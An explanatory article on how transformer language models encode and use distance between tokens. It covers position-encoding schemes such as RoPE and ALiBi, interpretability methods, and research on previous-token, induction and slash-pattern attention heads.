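# How transformer language models represent the distance between tokens

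## What does distance mean to a model that sees only tokens?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a list of tokens and, at each position, computes a probability for every possible next token. To do this well, it needs some measure of distance. An adjective is usually close to its noun, a closing bracket has to match one that opened earlier, and in text wrapped at 30 characters, a newline becomes likely as the line fills up. Attention, the operation that moves information from one token to another, doesn't provide a measure of distance by itself, so designers build one in, and models learn others during training. Most of what we know about the learned measures comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks.

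### Three ways to measure the same gap

A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a newline that the model handles as one unit. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which is a sequence of 36 if split into characters and 7 if split into words. Current models use a mix of token sizes between these extremes. Common words get their own tokens, rarer ones are split into pieces such as "cious" or "ing", and single characters stay in the vocabulary so that any word can be expressed. The model receives each token as an integer, its ID, and looks up a trained vector for it. The ID of "grandma" contains no information about the word's seven letters. If the model needs the word's width on the page, training has to encode it in the vector.

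So "how far" can mean several things. Take this text, wrapped at 30 characters:

```
The ferry was late. We waited
on the pier. It rained.
```

Suppose each word, full stop and newline is one token, and each space belongs to the word after it (real tokenizers differ in detail).

| Token | Position in tokens | Character count | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| late | 4 | 18 | 1 |
| We | 6 | 22 | 2 |
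| waited | 7 | 29 | 2 |
| on | 9 | 2 | 2 |

Token distance is the difference between two tokens' positions in the list, so neighbours are at distance 1. The distance from "late" to "We" is 2, and so is the distance from "waited" to "on". The character count, which is the number of characters from the last newline through the end of the current token, rises by 4 from "late" to "We" but drops by 27 from "waited" to "on", because a line break between them resets it. Position in segments (here sentences, elsewhere list items or paragraphs) changes from "late" to "We" but stays the same from "waited" to "on", despite the line break.

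Each measure matters for a different prediction. After "waited", the line has room for one more character, which is enough for a punctuation mark but not for a space and another word, so a newline comes next. The token position, 7, and the sentence number, 2, are not enough to predict this. The position encodings described below supply only token positions or token distances, so a model that tracks characters or sentences has to compute those counts from the tokens.

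### Hidden states and attention heads

For each token, the model holds a vector called the hidden state. Each layer reads a linear projection of this vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. What one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it. The hidden state has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so the hidden state has room for different quantities along different directions.

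A standard layer has an attention part, made of several heads side by side, followed by a small feed-forward network (an MLP) that processes each token separately. Only the heads move information between tokens. Write xᵢ for the hidden state at position i. A head multiplies it by three trained matrices to get a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ, and then computes:

```
score      sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d              (d = length of the query and key)
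weight     αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)     (sum over all l ≤ i)
output     W_O Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ                   (added to the hidden state at i)
```

The middle line is the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Three tokens with scores 2, 0 and 0 get weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Because the weights sum to 1, a head must always attend to some token. A token that takes a large share of the weight regardless of its relevance is called an attention sink. The condition l ≤ i is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

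Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head's computation has two parts. The QK circuit, W_QᵀW_K, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, W_O W_V, determines what it copies from there. A head can therefore have a purely positional QK circuit, for example one that always attends one token back, while its OV circuit copies whatever content is at that position.

### Why attention alone cannot tell word order

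The score sᵢⱼ contains the two hidden states and nothing about i or j. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, a survey written with the help of OpenAI's Codex, gives the consequence in one line. Let X be the list of input vectors and P any reshuffling of the list. Without a mask,

```
Attn(PX) = P Attn(X)
```

so shuffled input gives the same outputs, shuffled in the same way. In "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the token "bites" would receive exactly the same weighted average, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Stacking more layers does not help, since the next layer gets the same vectors again, only in another order.

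The causal mask breaks this symmetry, since "bites" can attend to "dog" in the first sentence and to "man" in the second. The mask provides a direction, but Li adds that this is not the same as a fine representation of distance. Compare "dog man bites" with "man dog bites". In the first layer, the output at "bites" is the same for both, because "bites" can attend to the same three tokens. The output can differ only from the second layer on, when the hidden states of "dog" and "man" depend on which came first. Transformers with no explicit position encoding (NoPE) have to derive all their information about distance from such differences.

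### How designers supply position

The original transformer of 2017 added a fixed vector to each token's vector at the input. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, give its entries, which come in sine and cosine pairs. For position m the vector is

```
p(m) = [ sin(m g₁), cos(m g₁), sin(m g₂), cos(m g₂), … ]
gₙ = 10000^(−2(n−1)/d),   n = 1, …, d/2
```

where d is here the length of the whole vector. Li compares the pairs to clocks that run at different speeds. With d = 8 there are four of them, turning by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. The fast clock separates neighbouring positions but comes round again after about six tokens, and the slow ones keep apart positions that the fast one confuses. These vectors label absolute positions, yet relative distance is implicit in them: the dot product of p(m) and p(m′) is the sum of cos((m − m′)gₙ) over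 all pairs, which depends only on the difference. For d = 8 it comes to 4 at distance 0, 3.54 at distance 1 and 1.70 at distance 10. The model never takes this dot product directly, because the position vectors are mixed with the token vectors and pass through W_Q and W_K first. Training has to find the pattern.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 replaced the formula with a table of learned position embeddings, one vector for each position. The model has no vector for any position beyond the table's last row. Nothing in the design makes the vectors for positions 137 and 138 similar, so any similarity between them comes from training.

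Other schemes leave the input alone and change the attention scores. In T5, an encoder-decoder model from Google, each head learns a number for each range of distances and adds it to the score. Short distances have narrow ranges and long distances have wide ones, on a roughly logarithmic scale. ALiBi, which the open model BLOOM uses, subtracts a penalty that grows in a straight line:

```
T5:      sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + b(range of j − i)
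ALiBi:   sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d − m |i − j|
```

The slope m differs from head to head. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, a constant penalty per token of distance multiplies a key's relative weight by a constant factor per token. At a slope of 0.5, a key four tokens back loses 2 points, so its weight relative to the current token's is e⁻², or about 14%, of what it would be based on content alone.

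### Rotary position embedding

RoPE, short for rotary position embedding, multiplies where T5 and ALiBi add. It cuts each query and each key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, write the resulting score (leaving out the division by √d) as

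```
(Rⁱqᵢ)ᵀ(Rʲkⱼ) = qᵢᵀ R^(j−i) kⱼ = Σₙ (qᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾)ᵀ ρ(gₙ)^(j−i) kⱼ⁽ⁿ⁾

gₙ = base^(−2(n−1)/d),   n = 1, …, d/2
```

Here qᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ and kⱼ⁽ⁿ⁾ are the n-th pairs of the query and the key, ρ(g) is the rotation of a plane by g radians, and R is the matrix with these rotations along its diagonal. The frequencies are those of the sinusoids, except that d is now the length of a head's query and designers can choose the base (10,000 by default). Absolute position drops out at the first equals sign. Transposing a rotation reverses it, so the query contributes −i turns and the key contributes j, leaving j − i turns.

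We can show the cancellation with the fastest pair, which turns by 1 radian per token, using a query and key that are both the arrow (1, 0) before rotation.

| | Query at 5, key at 3 | Query at 12, key at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated query | (0.284, −0.959) | (0.844, −0.537) |
| Rotated key | (−0.990, 0.141) | (−0.839, −0.544) |
| Dot product | −0.416 | −0.416 |

The arrows point in different directions in the two columns, but the product is cos(2) in both. If the key moves and the content stays the same, the product changes to 0.54 at a distance of one token, −0.99 at three and 0.96 at six. Because the product rises and falls with distance, a single pair cannot rank distances, and a head has to combine several pairs.

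Whether RoPE makes attention fade with distance depends on the queries and keys that a head has learned. It is commonly believed to have this effect, and its designers offered that as a reason for the scheme. Barbero and colleagues found that the scores tend to fall with distance when every query and key is a vector of ones. With random Gaussian vectors the decline disappeared, and they proved that the expected score is then zero at every distance. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) still describes a bias towards recent tokens as the common feature of most relative encodings. That is true of ALiBi by construction, but for RoPE it depends on the head. *Group Representational Position Encoding* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that ALiBi and RoPE fit one algebraic framework, in which the score depends on position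 only through the offset j − i, so the disagreement is about what heads do with the offset, not whether RoPE is relative.

In attention without RoPE, one can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix and W_K by the matching inverse without changing any score, so single coordinates of a query have no fixed meaning. Tran and colleagues prove that RoPE removes most of this freedom, leaving only rescaling and rotation within each pair of coordinates. This makes it meaningful to ask how much a given head in a trained model relies on each frequency.

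Models that use sinusoidal or learned position embeddings add them to the residual stream at the input, where they are available to every layer. RoPE rotates queries and keys but usually not values, so it doesn't add position information to the hidden state directly. Any position information in a RoPE model's hidden states comes through the attention weights.

### What current open models use

RoPE is still the usual method, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, and Li's table of published designs, current to August 2026, supports this for open models since 2022. The details vary considerably between models. Llama 3 raises the base to 500,000 and Qwen3 to a million, which makes the slow pairs of dimensions rotate even more slowly and suits longer texts. GLM-5 splits each query and key into 64 dimensions that rotate and 192 that do not.

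Many recent models alternate local layers, in which a token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, with global layers that reach the whole text, and encode position differently in each. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) specifies ordinary RoPE with base 10,000 for the local layers and p-RoPE with base 1,000,000 for the global ones. Barbero and colleagues proposed p-RoPE, a variant that drops the slowest rotations. According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), only the first quarter of the pairs rotate in Gemma 4's global layers, and the rest compare content regardless of position. Some models leave position encoding out of certain layers entirely. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka lists Tiny Aya and Arcee Trinity among those that use RoPE in local layers and no encoding in global ones, while SmolLM3 omits RoPE in every fourth layer.

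Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has no RoPE, as Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. It gets order information from 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent mechanism in which older information decays. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, keeps all 69 layers. Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab, instead adds a learned distance bias computed from the query and key states. Raschka found in its configuration that the bias covers 512 tokens in local layers and 1,024 in global ones. A global head can attend further back than that, but the bias doesn't distinguish a token 2,000 places back from one 20,000 places back.

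### How researchers look inside

A positional encoding gives a model information about token positions. Researchers use several methods to study how the model uses this information, some of which only describe hidden states while others alter them.

A probe is a simple model, often a linear one, that an experimenter trains to read a quantity from hidden states. To probe for the character count, one would collect hidden states h from many wrapped texts, fit w · h + b to the known counts, and test the fit on other texts. A good fit shows that the information is present in a form the probe can read, but the model may not use it. The probe may also be reading a correlated quantity instead. In ordinary prose, the character count rises with the number of tokens since the newline, so distinguishing the two requires texts with unusually long or short words. A failed probe provides little evidence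 about any quantity other than the one it was trained to read. Dawes and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which probes could not recover absolute position from models that mix local layers with unencoded global ones, and they note that this did not settle whether relative position could be recovered.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without needing a target quantity. The vectors can then be plotted along the top two or three directions. Elhage and colleagues ran PCA on token embeddings and found them concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. To study distance, one can average the hidden states at each position, apply PCA to the averages, and see whether they line up along a curve, often called a manifold in this literature. It is easy to read too much into these plots, because vectors can vary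 a lot along a direction that matters little to the output, and vectors that merely change smoothly with position can produce neat curves under PCA whatever the model does with them.

Sparse features come from training a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … so that each hidden state is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them:

```
h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …     (most of the f's are zero)
```

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from the hidden states at one place in the model, and a crosscoder learns one from several layers together. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, so a dictionary can reveal quantities that no one thought to probe for. They label the features afterwards by looking at the texts on which each is active, and the labels can be wrong. The method also handles continuous quantities awkwardly. A dictionary may split a character count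 into many features, each active over one stretch of the line, and a larger dictionary may split it more finely, so the number of features depends partly on the dictionary.

Ablation removes something from the model and measures how much its predictions worsen. The experimenter sets a head's output to zero or to its average, or deletes one direction from the hidden states, then runs the remaining layers. If deleting the direction that tracks the character count worsens the prediction of newlines and little else, that is good evidence that the model uses that direction. Setting an output to zero can itself worsen predictions, because later layers may never have received such a state in training. Replacing it with an average is less disruptive. If predictions don't worsen, the result is also hard to interpret, since another head may carry the same information.

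Patching replaces part of a hidden state with its value from a run on a different input. Suppose the ferry text had a newline after "late.", so that "We waited" began a new line and the character count at "waited" was 9 instead of 29. An experimenter can take the hidden state at "waited" from that run, insert it at the same layer in the run on the original text, and run the later layers. If the probability of a newline drops sharply, the patched state contained the information that made the difference. But the extra newline also moved "waited" from token position 7 to 8 and put its sentence at the start of a line, and patching the whole vector transfers that information too. To attribute the effect to the character count, the experimenter has to patch only the directions that seem to hold it and check the result on inputs where the token position stays the same.

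## How does an attention head find the token a fixed distance back?

RoPE makes every attention score depend on the offset between two tokens, but a head can use that offset in many ways or hardly at all. At one extreme, positional heads attend to tokens based on where they are rather than what they are. The clearest examples attend to the current token, the previous token or the token two places back, whatever the text. Researchers found such heads before RoPE existed by measuring how far back each head attends.

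### Measuring attention distance

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, ran 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. For each head they averaged the distance between the attending token and the attended one, weighted by attention:

```
mean distance = Σ αᵢⱼ (i − j) / Σ αᵢⱼ      (sums over all sentences and all j ≤ i)
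```

The measurements exclude attention to each sentence's first token, an attention sink that received 57% of all attention on average. Mean attention distance was shortest in layers 2 to 4 (counting from 0) and longest in the deepest layers, though it varied a lot between heads in the same layer. The head with the longest mean distance, 14.2 tokens, was in layer 5 and attended to words in repeated phrases.

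A mean distance of five tokens could come from a head that always attends five tokens back, or from one that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and the ten before it. Vig and Belinkov therefore added a measure of how much a head's attention changes from sentence to sentence:

```
variability = Σ |αᵢⱼ − ᾱᵢⱼ| / (2 Σ αᵢⱼ)
```

Here ᾱᵢⱼ is the average attention weight from position i to position j over all sentences, so a head with the same pattern on every sentence scores 0. Head 11 in layer 4, which attends to the previous token, scored 0.004, the lowest in the model. Low variability doesn't prove that a head attends a fixed distance back, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens also has low variability. GPT-2 small has one such head in layer 0.

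Attending to the previous token can make a head look specialized in grammar. About 42% of the previous-token head's attention linked words in a direct grammatical relation, more than for any other head. But 42% of adjacent token pairs in the corpus are in such a relation, so a head that ignored grammar and always attended one token back would get the same score.

Attention weights don't show which tokens a prediction needs, either. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small RoPE transformers on sequences in which each number follows from the previous two by a fixed rule. The heads put some weight on much earlier numbers, but when the researchers replaced the early part of a sequence with random numbers, the models still predicted the next number correctly at least 98% of the time.

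### Previous-token heads and induction heads

The best-known use of a previous-token head is in the induction circuit, which continues repeated text (Elhage and colleagues, 2021). *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this circuit as a forwarding head followed, in a later layer, by a matching head, which most researchers call an induction head.

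Suppose the text so far is "The ferry was late. The ferry". At "was", the previous-token head attends to "ferry" and copies some information about it into the hidden state. That hidden state then contains information about both the current token, "was", and the token before it, "ferry". At the second "ferry", the induction head's query matches keys that contain "ferry" as the previous token, so the head attends to "was" and copies it, which makes "was" more likely as the next token. Without the previous-token head, the key at "was" would contain nothing about "ferry". The second "ferry" could then match only the first "ferry", and copying from there would predict "ferry" again.

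The circuit needs exact distance in its first step only. The earlier occurrence may be five tokens back or five thousand, so the matching head should depend little on position. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, tested this without running any text through the models. With R again for RoPE's rotation, Bento compared the part of the QK circuit that changes with the offset Δ to the part that does not:

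```
ρ = average over Δ = 1, 2, 4, 8, …  of  ‖W_Qᵀ (R^Δ − I) W_K‖² / ‖W_Qᵀ W_K‖²
```

If ρ is 0, the head's scores are the same at all the sampled distances, for any input. Bento then measured each head's induction score, which is how strongly it continues repeated random sequences. In four RoPE models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between ρ and the induction score was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were all in the lowest 7% of heads by ρ in TinyLlama 1.1B, but only in the lowest 30% in Mistral 7B. A head with a low ρ is not necessarily an induction head, since many other functions also depend on content alone. Because ρ describes what the weights allow, a head with a high ρ may still not use position on a given text.

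### Building a previous-token head from rotations

Barbero and colleagues showed how a single RoPE head can attend to the token at a chosen distance r, whatever the tokens are. First, give every token the same key k, so that content can't affect the scores. Then give every token the same query, equal to k rotated *backwards* by r steps:

```
kⱼ = k  for every j          qᵢ = R^(−r) k  for every i
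```

RoPE now turns the key at position j forward by j steps and the query at position i forward by i steps. The query started r steps behind, so it ends up at i − r. It points the same way as the key exactly when j = i − r, which is the token r places back. For a token at distance d, the score is

```
score(d) = Σₙ |k⁽ⁿ⁾|² cos((d − r) gₙ)
```

where k⁽ⁿ⁾ and gₙ are again the key's pairs and their frequencies. With r = 0 the head attends to the current token, and with r = 1 to the previous one.

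If r = 1 and a head uses only the fastest pair, which turns by 1 radian per token, then the score at distance d is cos(d − 1) when the pair has length 1. In a 128-dimensional head with base 10,000, the next two pairs turn by about 0.866 and 0.750 radians per token, and we can add them one at a time.

| Distance back | 1 radian only | Adding 0.866 | Adding 0.750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 0.54 | 1.19 | 1.92 |
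| 1 (previous token) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.19 | 1.92 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 1.43 | 1.21 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.91 |

With only one pair, the token seven places back scores almost as high as the target, because it is six radians from the target, which is close to a full turn. The second pair has a different period and is out of step there, which lowers that token's score relative to the target's. At 45 tokens back, both pairs are nearly in step again (44 radians is almost exactly seven turns), so only the third pair separates that token from the target.

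Longer keys and queries sharpen the attention pattern because they enlarge the differences between scores, which determine the softmax weights. If we multiply all the scores by ten, the token seven places back gets 67% as much weight as the target with one pair, and 0.3% with two. Barbero and colleagues proved that, for any fixed text length, a RoPE head can bring the target's weight arbitrarily close to 1 by making the vectors long enough. The proof works even with one pair, since a pair never completes an exact number of full turns over a whole number of tokens. But the vectors might have to be enormous. With one pair, the exact score at 45 tokens back is 0.9998, so a head would have to multiply its scores by about 29,000 to reduce that token's weight to 1% of the target's. With three pairs, a factor of about 4 is enough.

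A first-layer head without position encoding (NoPE) can't find the token a fixed distance back. Barbero and colleagues prove this using a start token followed by two copies of another token. The copies have identical hidden states, so their keys and attention scores are also identical. Neither can receive more than half the attention, but a previous-token head would have to give nearly all of it to one of them. The proof covers only a single head. In deeper layers, the causal mask can make the copies' hidden states differ, so a NoPE model with several layers may still be able to contain such a head.

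### What Gemma 7B learned

Barbero and colleagues looked for this behavior in a trained model, Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 pairs each. A pair can add at most |q⁽ⁿ⁾| |k⁽ⁿ⁾| to a score, so they used the lengths of the pairs to bound how much each frequency could matter. Over ten quotations from Shakespeare, the slow pairs were much longer than the fast ones in every layer, and fast pairs had noticeable length mainly in the first and last layers. Two of the 16 heads in the first layer had unusually long fast pairs. Head 5 attends to the current token, and head 8 attends to the previous one. A head in the last layer also attends to the current token and relies mostly on the fastest pairs. Llama 3.1 8B has a similar head in its last layer.

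The purpose of the current-token heads is unclear. They copy information from a token back to the same token, where the residual stream already holds it. Barbero and colleagues suggest that these heads may result from a fault in training.

If these heads followed the construction exactly, the query and the rotated key would be parallel at the target, and the score would equal the product of their lengths. In head 5, the score for the current token was typically 70 to 80% of that maximum. In head 8, the score for the previous token was only 18 to 45% of it. The paper calls the learned heads strikingly similar to the construction, which seems fair for head 5 but too strong for head 8. Even without a close fit, head 8 attends far more to the previous token than to the current one. The gap between their scores was at least about 10.6 points, which gives the current token at most about 1/40,000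 of the previous token's weight.

Some heads combine position with content. One head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, as it is for the "m" in "I'm", and otherwise attends to the start token. An apostrophe directly before the current token scores about 7, the start token about 2, and most other tokens below zero. The fast pairs seem to restrict the match to the previous position, and slow pairs help separate the start token from the rest.

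The length of a pair is only indirect evidence of how much a head uses it. A very slow pair adds nearly the same amount to the score of every nearby token with the same key, and adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't change the softmax output. So a slow pair can be long and still have almost no effect on which nearby token a positional head attends to.

### Does RoPE make attention fade with distance?

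The original argument that RoPE scores decay with distance covers only queries and keys that already point the same way, and it holds in that case. With 64 pairs of length 1, base 10,000 and identical queries and keys, the score is 64 at distance 0, 62 at distance 1, 43 at distance 10 and 31 at distance 100. The fast-rotating pairs move out of alignment first and the slow ones later, so the total declines, with some fluctuation.

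Barbero and colleagues object that a trained head need not start from aligned vectors. If we reverse the sign of the query, the score rises from −64 at distance 0 to −31 at distance 100. If we instead rotate the original query backwards by ten steps, its curve moves ten tokens back, so the score is 43 at the current token and 64 ten tokens back. Their Proposition 3.1 generalizes this by showing that for any nonzero query and any distance, some key gets its highest score at exactly that distance. Their Proposition 3.2 is the result for random Gaussian vectors given earlier. They also drew one random query and one random key, repeated them along the whole text, and again found no clear decline.

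These results refute the claim that RoPE by itself guarantees decay. They don't establish how often trained heads favour nearby tokens, since trained queries and keys are not random, and a key that peaks at distance 500 may exist without any model learning it. Gemma's previous-token head is only weak evidence against a preference for nearby tokens, because it attends to a token one position back and departs from simple decay only by giving the current token less weight. Heads that prefer a distant offset would be stronger evidence.

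### Position and content as opposites

So far, "positional" has meant a pattern visible in an attention map. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines it by how a head's scores respond when the earlier tokens are reordered. Suppose a head attends from the last token and gives "red", "blue" and "green" the scores 5, 1 and 1. Now swap "red" and "blue" in the input to that head. If the scores are still 5, 1 and 1, so that "blue" now gets the 5, the head acts positionally. If they become 1, 5 and 1, so that "red" keeps its 5 in its new place, the head acts symbolically. The full definitions require this for every possible reordering. They apply to one head on one input, so a head can act differently on different texts. A NoPE head always acts symbolically. A RoPE head acts positionally whenever all the earlier keys are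 equal, as in the construction above.

Their exclusion theorem says that a head can come close to both behaviours at once only if it gives nearly the same score to every earlier token:

```
Var(λ) ≤ ( ‖δ_pos‖² + ‖δ_sym‖² ) / ( (n−1)! · (n−1) )
```

Here λ is the list of scores from the last token, n, to the n − 1 tokens before it. δ_pos lists how much the score at each position changes when other content moves there, over all reorderings, and δ_sym lists how much the score of each piece of content changes when it moves elsewhere. The division turns the two sums into averages. To see why the theorem holds, write a(k, j) for the score that the content of token k would get at position j. The difference between any two actual scores then splits in two:

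```
a(j, j) − a(k, k) = [a(j, j) − a(k, j)] + [a(k, j) − a(k, k)]
```

The left bracket is the change in score when the content changes but the position stays the same, so it is zero for a positional head. The right bracket is the change in score when the same content moves to another position, so it is zero for a symbolic head. If both are small for every pair of tokens, all the scores are nearly equal. A head that attends evenly to everything therefore satisfies both definitions, which explains the blind spot in the variability measure used on GPT-2.

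To score real heads, Urrutia and colleagues gave models a list of 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. They swapped pairs of sentences and recorded whether attention from the last token stayed at the same positions (positional) or followed the sentences (symbolic), averaging the attention within each sentence. In Gemma 2 2B, heads in early layers tended to act positionally and heads in late layers symbolically, and the positional and symbolic scores were negatively correlated. They also tested two Qwen2 models and two Llama 3.2 models, with up to 3 billion parameters.

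They then treated each pair of dimensions as a separate small head. In Gemma 2, slow pairs acted symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. In some heads, the fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which by the theorem means they spread attention almost evenly.

### Controlling which frequencies a head can use

The scores show a correlation between frequency and behaviour. To test this more directly, Urrutia and colleagues trained tiny transformers with one layer, one head and a single RoPE frequency, which they varied between training runs. In the index task, the model reads 32 tokens followed by a number j and has to output the token at position j. In the retrieval task, the model reads symbols paired with numbers and has to output the number paired with a given symbol. They also prove that a head acting symbolically can't solve the index task, and that a simple head acting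 positionally can't solve the retrieval task.

A head can solve the index task with nearly the same construction as a previous-token head. All keys are equal, but the query's rotation depends on j, the number in the last token, which sets the distance. The trained models learned this arrangement, with keys aligned in one direction and queries spread out by angle. The index task required the higher frequencies in the tested range, while retrieval required the lower ones. Index models with too low a frequency failed most often on answers in the middle of the text, and retrieval models with too high a frequency did worst near the ends.

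A third task combined the two demands. A symbol appears twice with different numbers, and the model has to return the number from the symbol's later occurrence. One frequency was not enough, but two were sufficient when one was zero and the other small. The unrotated pair of dimensions finds both occurrences by content, and the slowly rotating pair gives the nearer one a slightly higher score.

These experiments show which frequencies a very small model needs to learn a task. Urrutia and colleagues did not test how removing frequencies from Gemma, Qwen or Llama changes their answers, so the experiments don't show which frequencies those models need.

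### Slash patterns

If we draw attention as a grid, with a row for each attending token and a column for each attended one, a head that attends a fixed distance back produces a diagonal stripe. Cheng and colleagues call this a slash pattern. For an offset Δ, they average the attention that each token pays to the token Δ places back:

```
slash score(Δ) = average over prompts and over i > Δ of α(i, i−Δ)
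```

They looked for heads with a slash score of at least 0.1 in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 500 texts of 6,000 tokens and excluding the first four positions. At that length, a head that attended evenly to every token would score about 0.0015 at small offsets, so a score of 0.1 shows a clear preference, though far from exclusive attention. All three models had such heads, with offsets from 0 to 4. The stripes persisted in texts of random tokens, where most of the heads kept more than half their original score. This rules out the explanation that the heads respond to a regularity of language that recurs at a fixed distance.

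Cheng and colleagues begin their explanation with the queries and keys before rotation. If all of a head's keys, or all of its queries, pointed in the same direction, the matrix that lists them would have rank one. To measure how close real heads come to this, they divided the square of the matrix's largest singular value by the sum of its squared entries. Averaged over the slash heads of each model, this ratio exceeded 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both. The hidden states varied much more from token to token, and the weight matrices also contained much more varied directions. The similarity among the queries or keys must therefore come from how the weights act on the hidden states.

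Cheng and colleagues traced this in the first layer, where the hidden states are the token vectors. In Gemma and Llama, the token vectors lie roughly on a cone, so they share a component along one direction and differ in the others. The query and key matrices of slash heads amplify the shared component. Qwen2.5 adds trained constants to every query and key, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the effect in that model to the large size of these constants.

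Once the queries and keys barely depend on the tokens, the score is a function of distance alone:

```
score(i, j) ≈ Σₙ Aₙ cos(gₙ (i − j) + φₙ)
```

The amplitudes Aₙ and phases φₙ are nearly the same for every pair of tokens. Setting φₙ = −r gₙ gives the construction of Barbero and colleagues, in which every cosine peaks at distance r. So real slash heads need enough waves that peak together at one distance and fall out of step at others, but they don't need perfectly equal keys or perfectly matched phases.

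To find out which frequencies matter, Cheng and colleagues divided the 64 frequencies into fast, medium and slow thirds, left six pairs in one third unrotated, and recomputed the attention. Slash scores fell most when the unrotated pairs were fast, less when they were medium and least when they were slow. This causal test of the attention pattern is stronger evidence than the lengths of the pairs, but it doesn't show how the change affects the model's predictions.

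Training can produce this kind of head under suitable conditions. Cheng and colleagues prove it for a simplified two-layer transformer that learns to predict y from x after a list of x, y examples. They assume that all token vectors share a component, as on the cone, and that the cosines of the relevant frequencies add up to something close to a single spike:

```
| Σₛ cos(gₛ x) − C₁ δ₀(x) − C₂ | ≤ ε        for every offset x up to the text length
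```

δ₀(x) is 1 at x = 0 and 0 elsewhere, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and ε is a small error. The other frequencies, which handle content, must be very low. Gradient descent then makes the first layer attend almost entirely to the previous token, so that each y receives information about its x. The second layer learns to attend to the examples whose x matches the question. Together they form an induction circuit. The proof relies on strong simplifications: most of the weights are fixed, and the procedure trains the layers one after the other. The conditions are sufficient, and other routes to the same pattern may exist. When the researchers summed the cosines of the frequencies that slash heads in the three large models use most, they did find a spike like the one the proof assumes.

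Slash patterns also occur at offsets above 500 tokens, such as a stripe 937 tokens back in one first-layer head of Qwen2.5. These patterns persist in random text and occur with the same near-identical queries or keys. Such distant preferences are expected if attention does not automatically decay with distance, but these ones are weak. Cheng and colleagues set the threshold for them at 0.001, and on a 6,000-token text a head that attended evenly would score between about 0.0002 and 0.0005 at such offsets. A head that gives 0.1% of its attention to a token 937 places back is not retrieving that token the way a previous-token head does.

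### Which frequencies carry position?

The three accounts agree that the lowest-frequency pairs contribute little to fixed-offset attention, but they disagree about the highest-frequency pairs. Barbero and colleagues found that positional heads in Gemma 7B rely on the very highest frequencies. Cheng and colleagues also found the high-frequency pairs most important, with a smaller role for medium-frequency ones. Urrutia and colleagues attribute positional behaviour to moderately high frequencies and report that the highest ones produce nearly even attention.

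Part of the disagreement is about which frequencies count as high. In Llama 3, the fast third in Cheng and colleagues' experiment runs from a pair that completes a turn in about 6 tokens to one that needs several hundred. That range includes most of what Urrutia and colleagues would call moderately high. The highest frequency that Urrutia and colleagues tried in the index task was about 0.19 radians per token, less than a fifth of RoPE's fastest. A faster pair would complete a full turn within the task's 32 tokens, making two positions look the same. A previous-token head can tolerate such repeats because other pairs cancel them.

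The way Urrutia and colleagues measured real models may explain more of it. They averaged attention over sentences of about six tokens. The fastest pair makes about one full turn over that distance, so its peaks and troughs would largely cancel within each sentence. The researchers also measured attention from the last token to a list of sentences before the question, where a previous-token head puts almost none of its attention. And they scored each pair on its own. In most heads of Gemma 7B the fast pairs are short, and a short pair alone produces small differences in score and so nearly even attention, even if it would sharpen the pattern when combined with others.

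The width of the target also affects which pairs a model relies on. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, trained a one-layer, one-head model to report whether a marked token lay within a window around a given distance. The model relied on slower pairs as the window widened. They also proved a version of this result with Fourier analysis, in which a narrow spike requires high frequencies and a broad bump consists mostly of low ones. On this account, a head needs fast pairs to distinguish the previous token from its neighbours, but can use slower ones to attend to a broad region.

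When Wang and colleagues let each head learn its own frequencies during training, the heads in deeper layers learned lower ones. This matches the shift from positional to symbolic heads in Gemma 2. However, the current-token heads in the last layers of Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 show that high-frequency pairs can still matter there.

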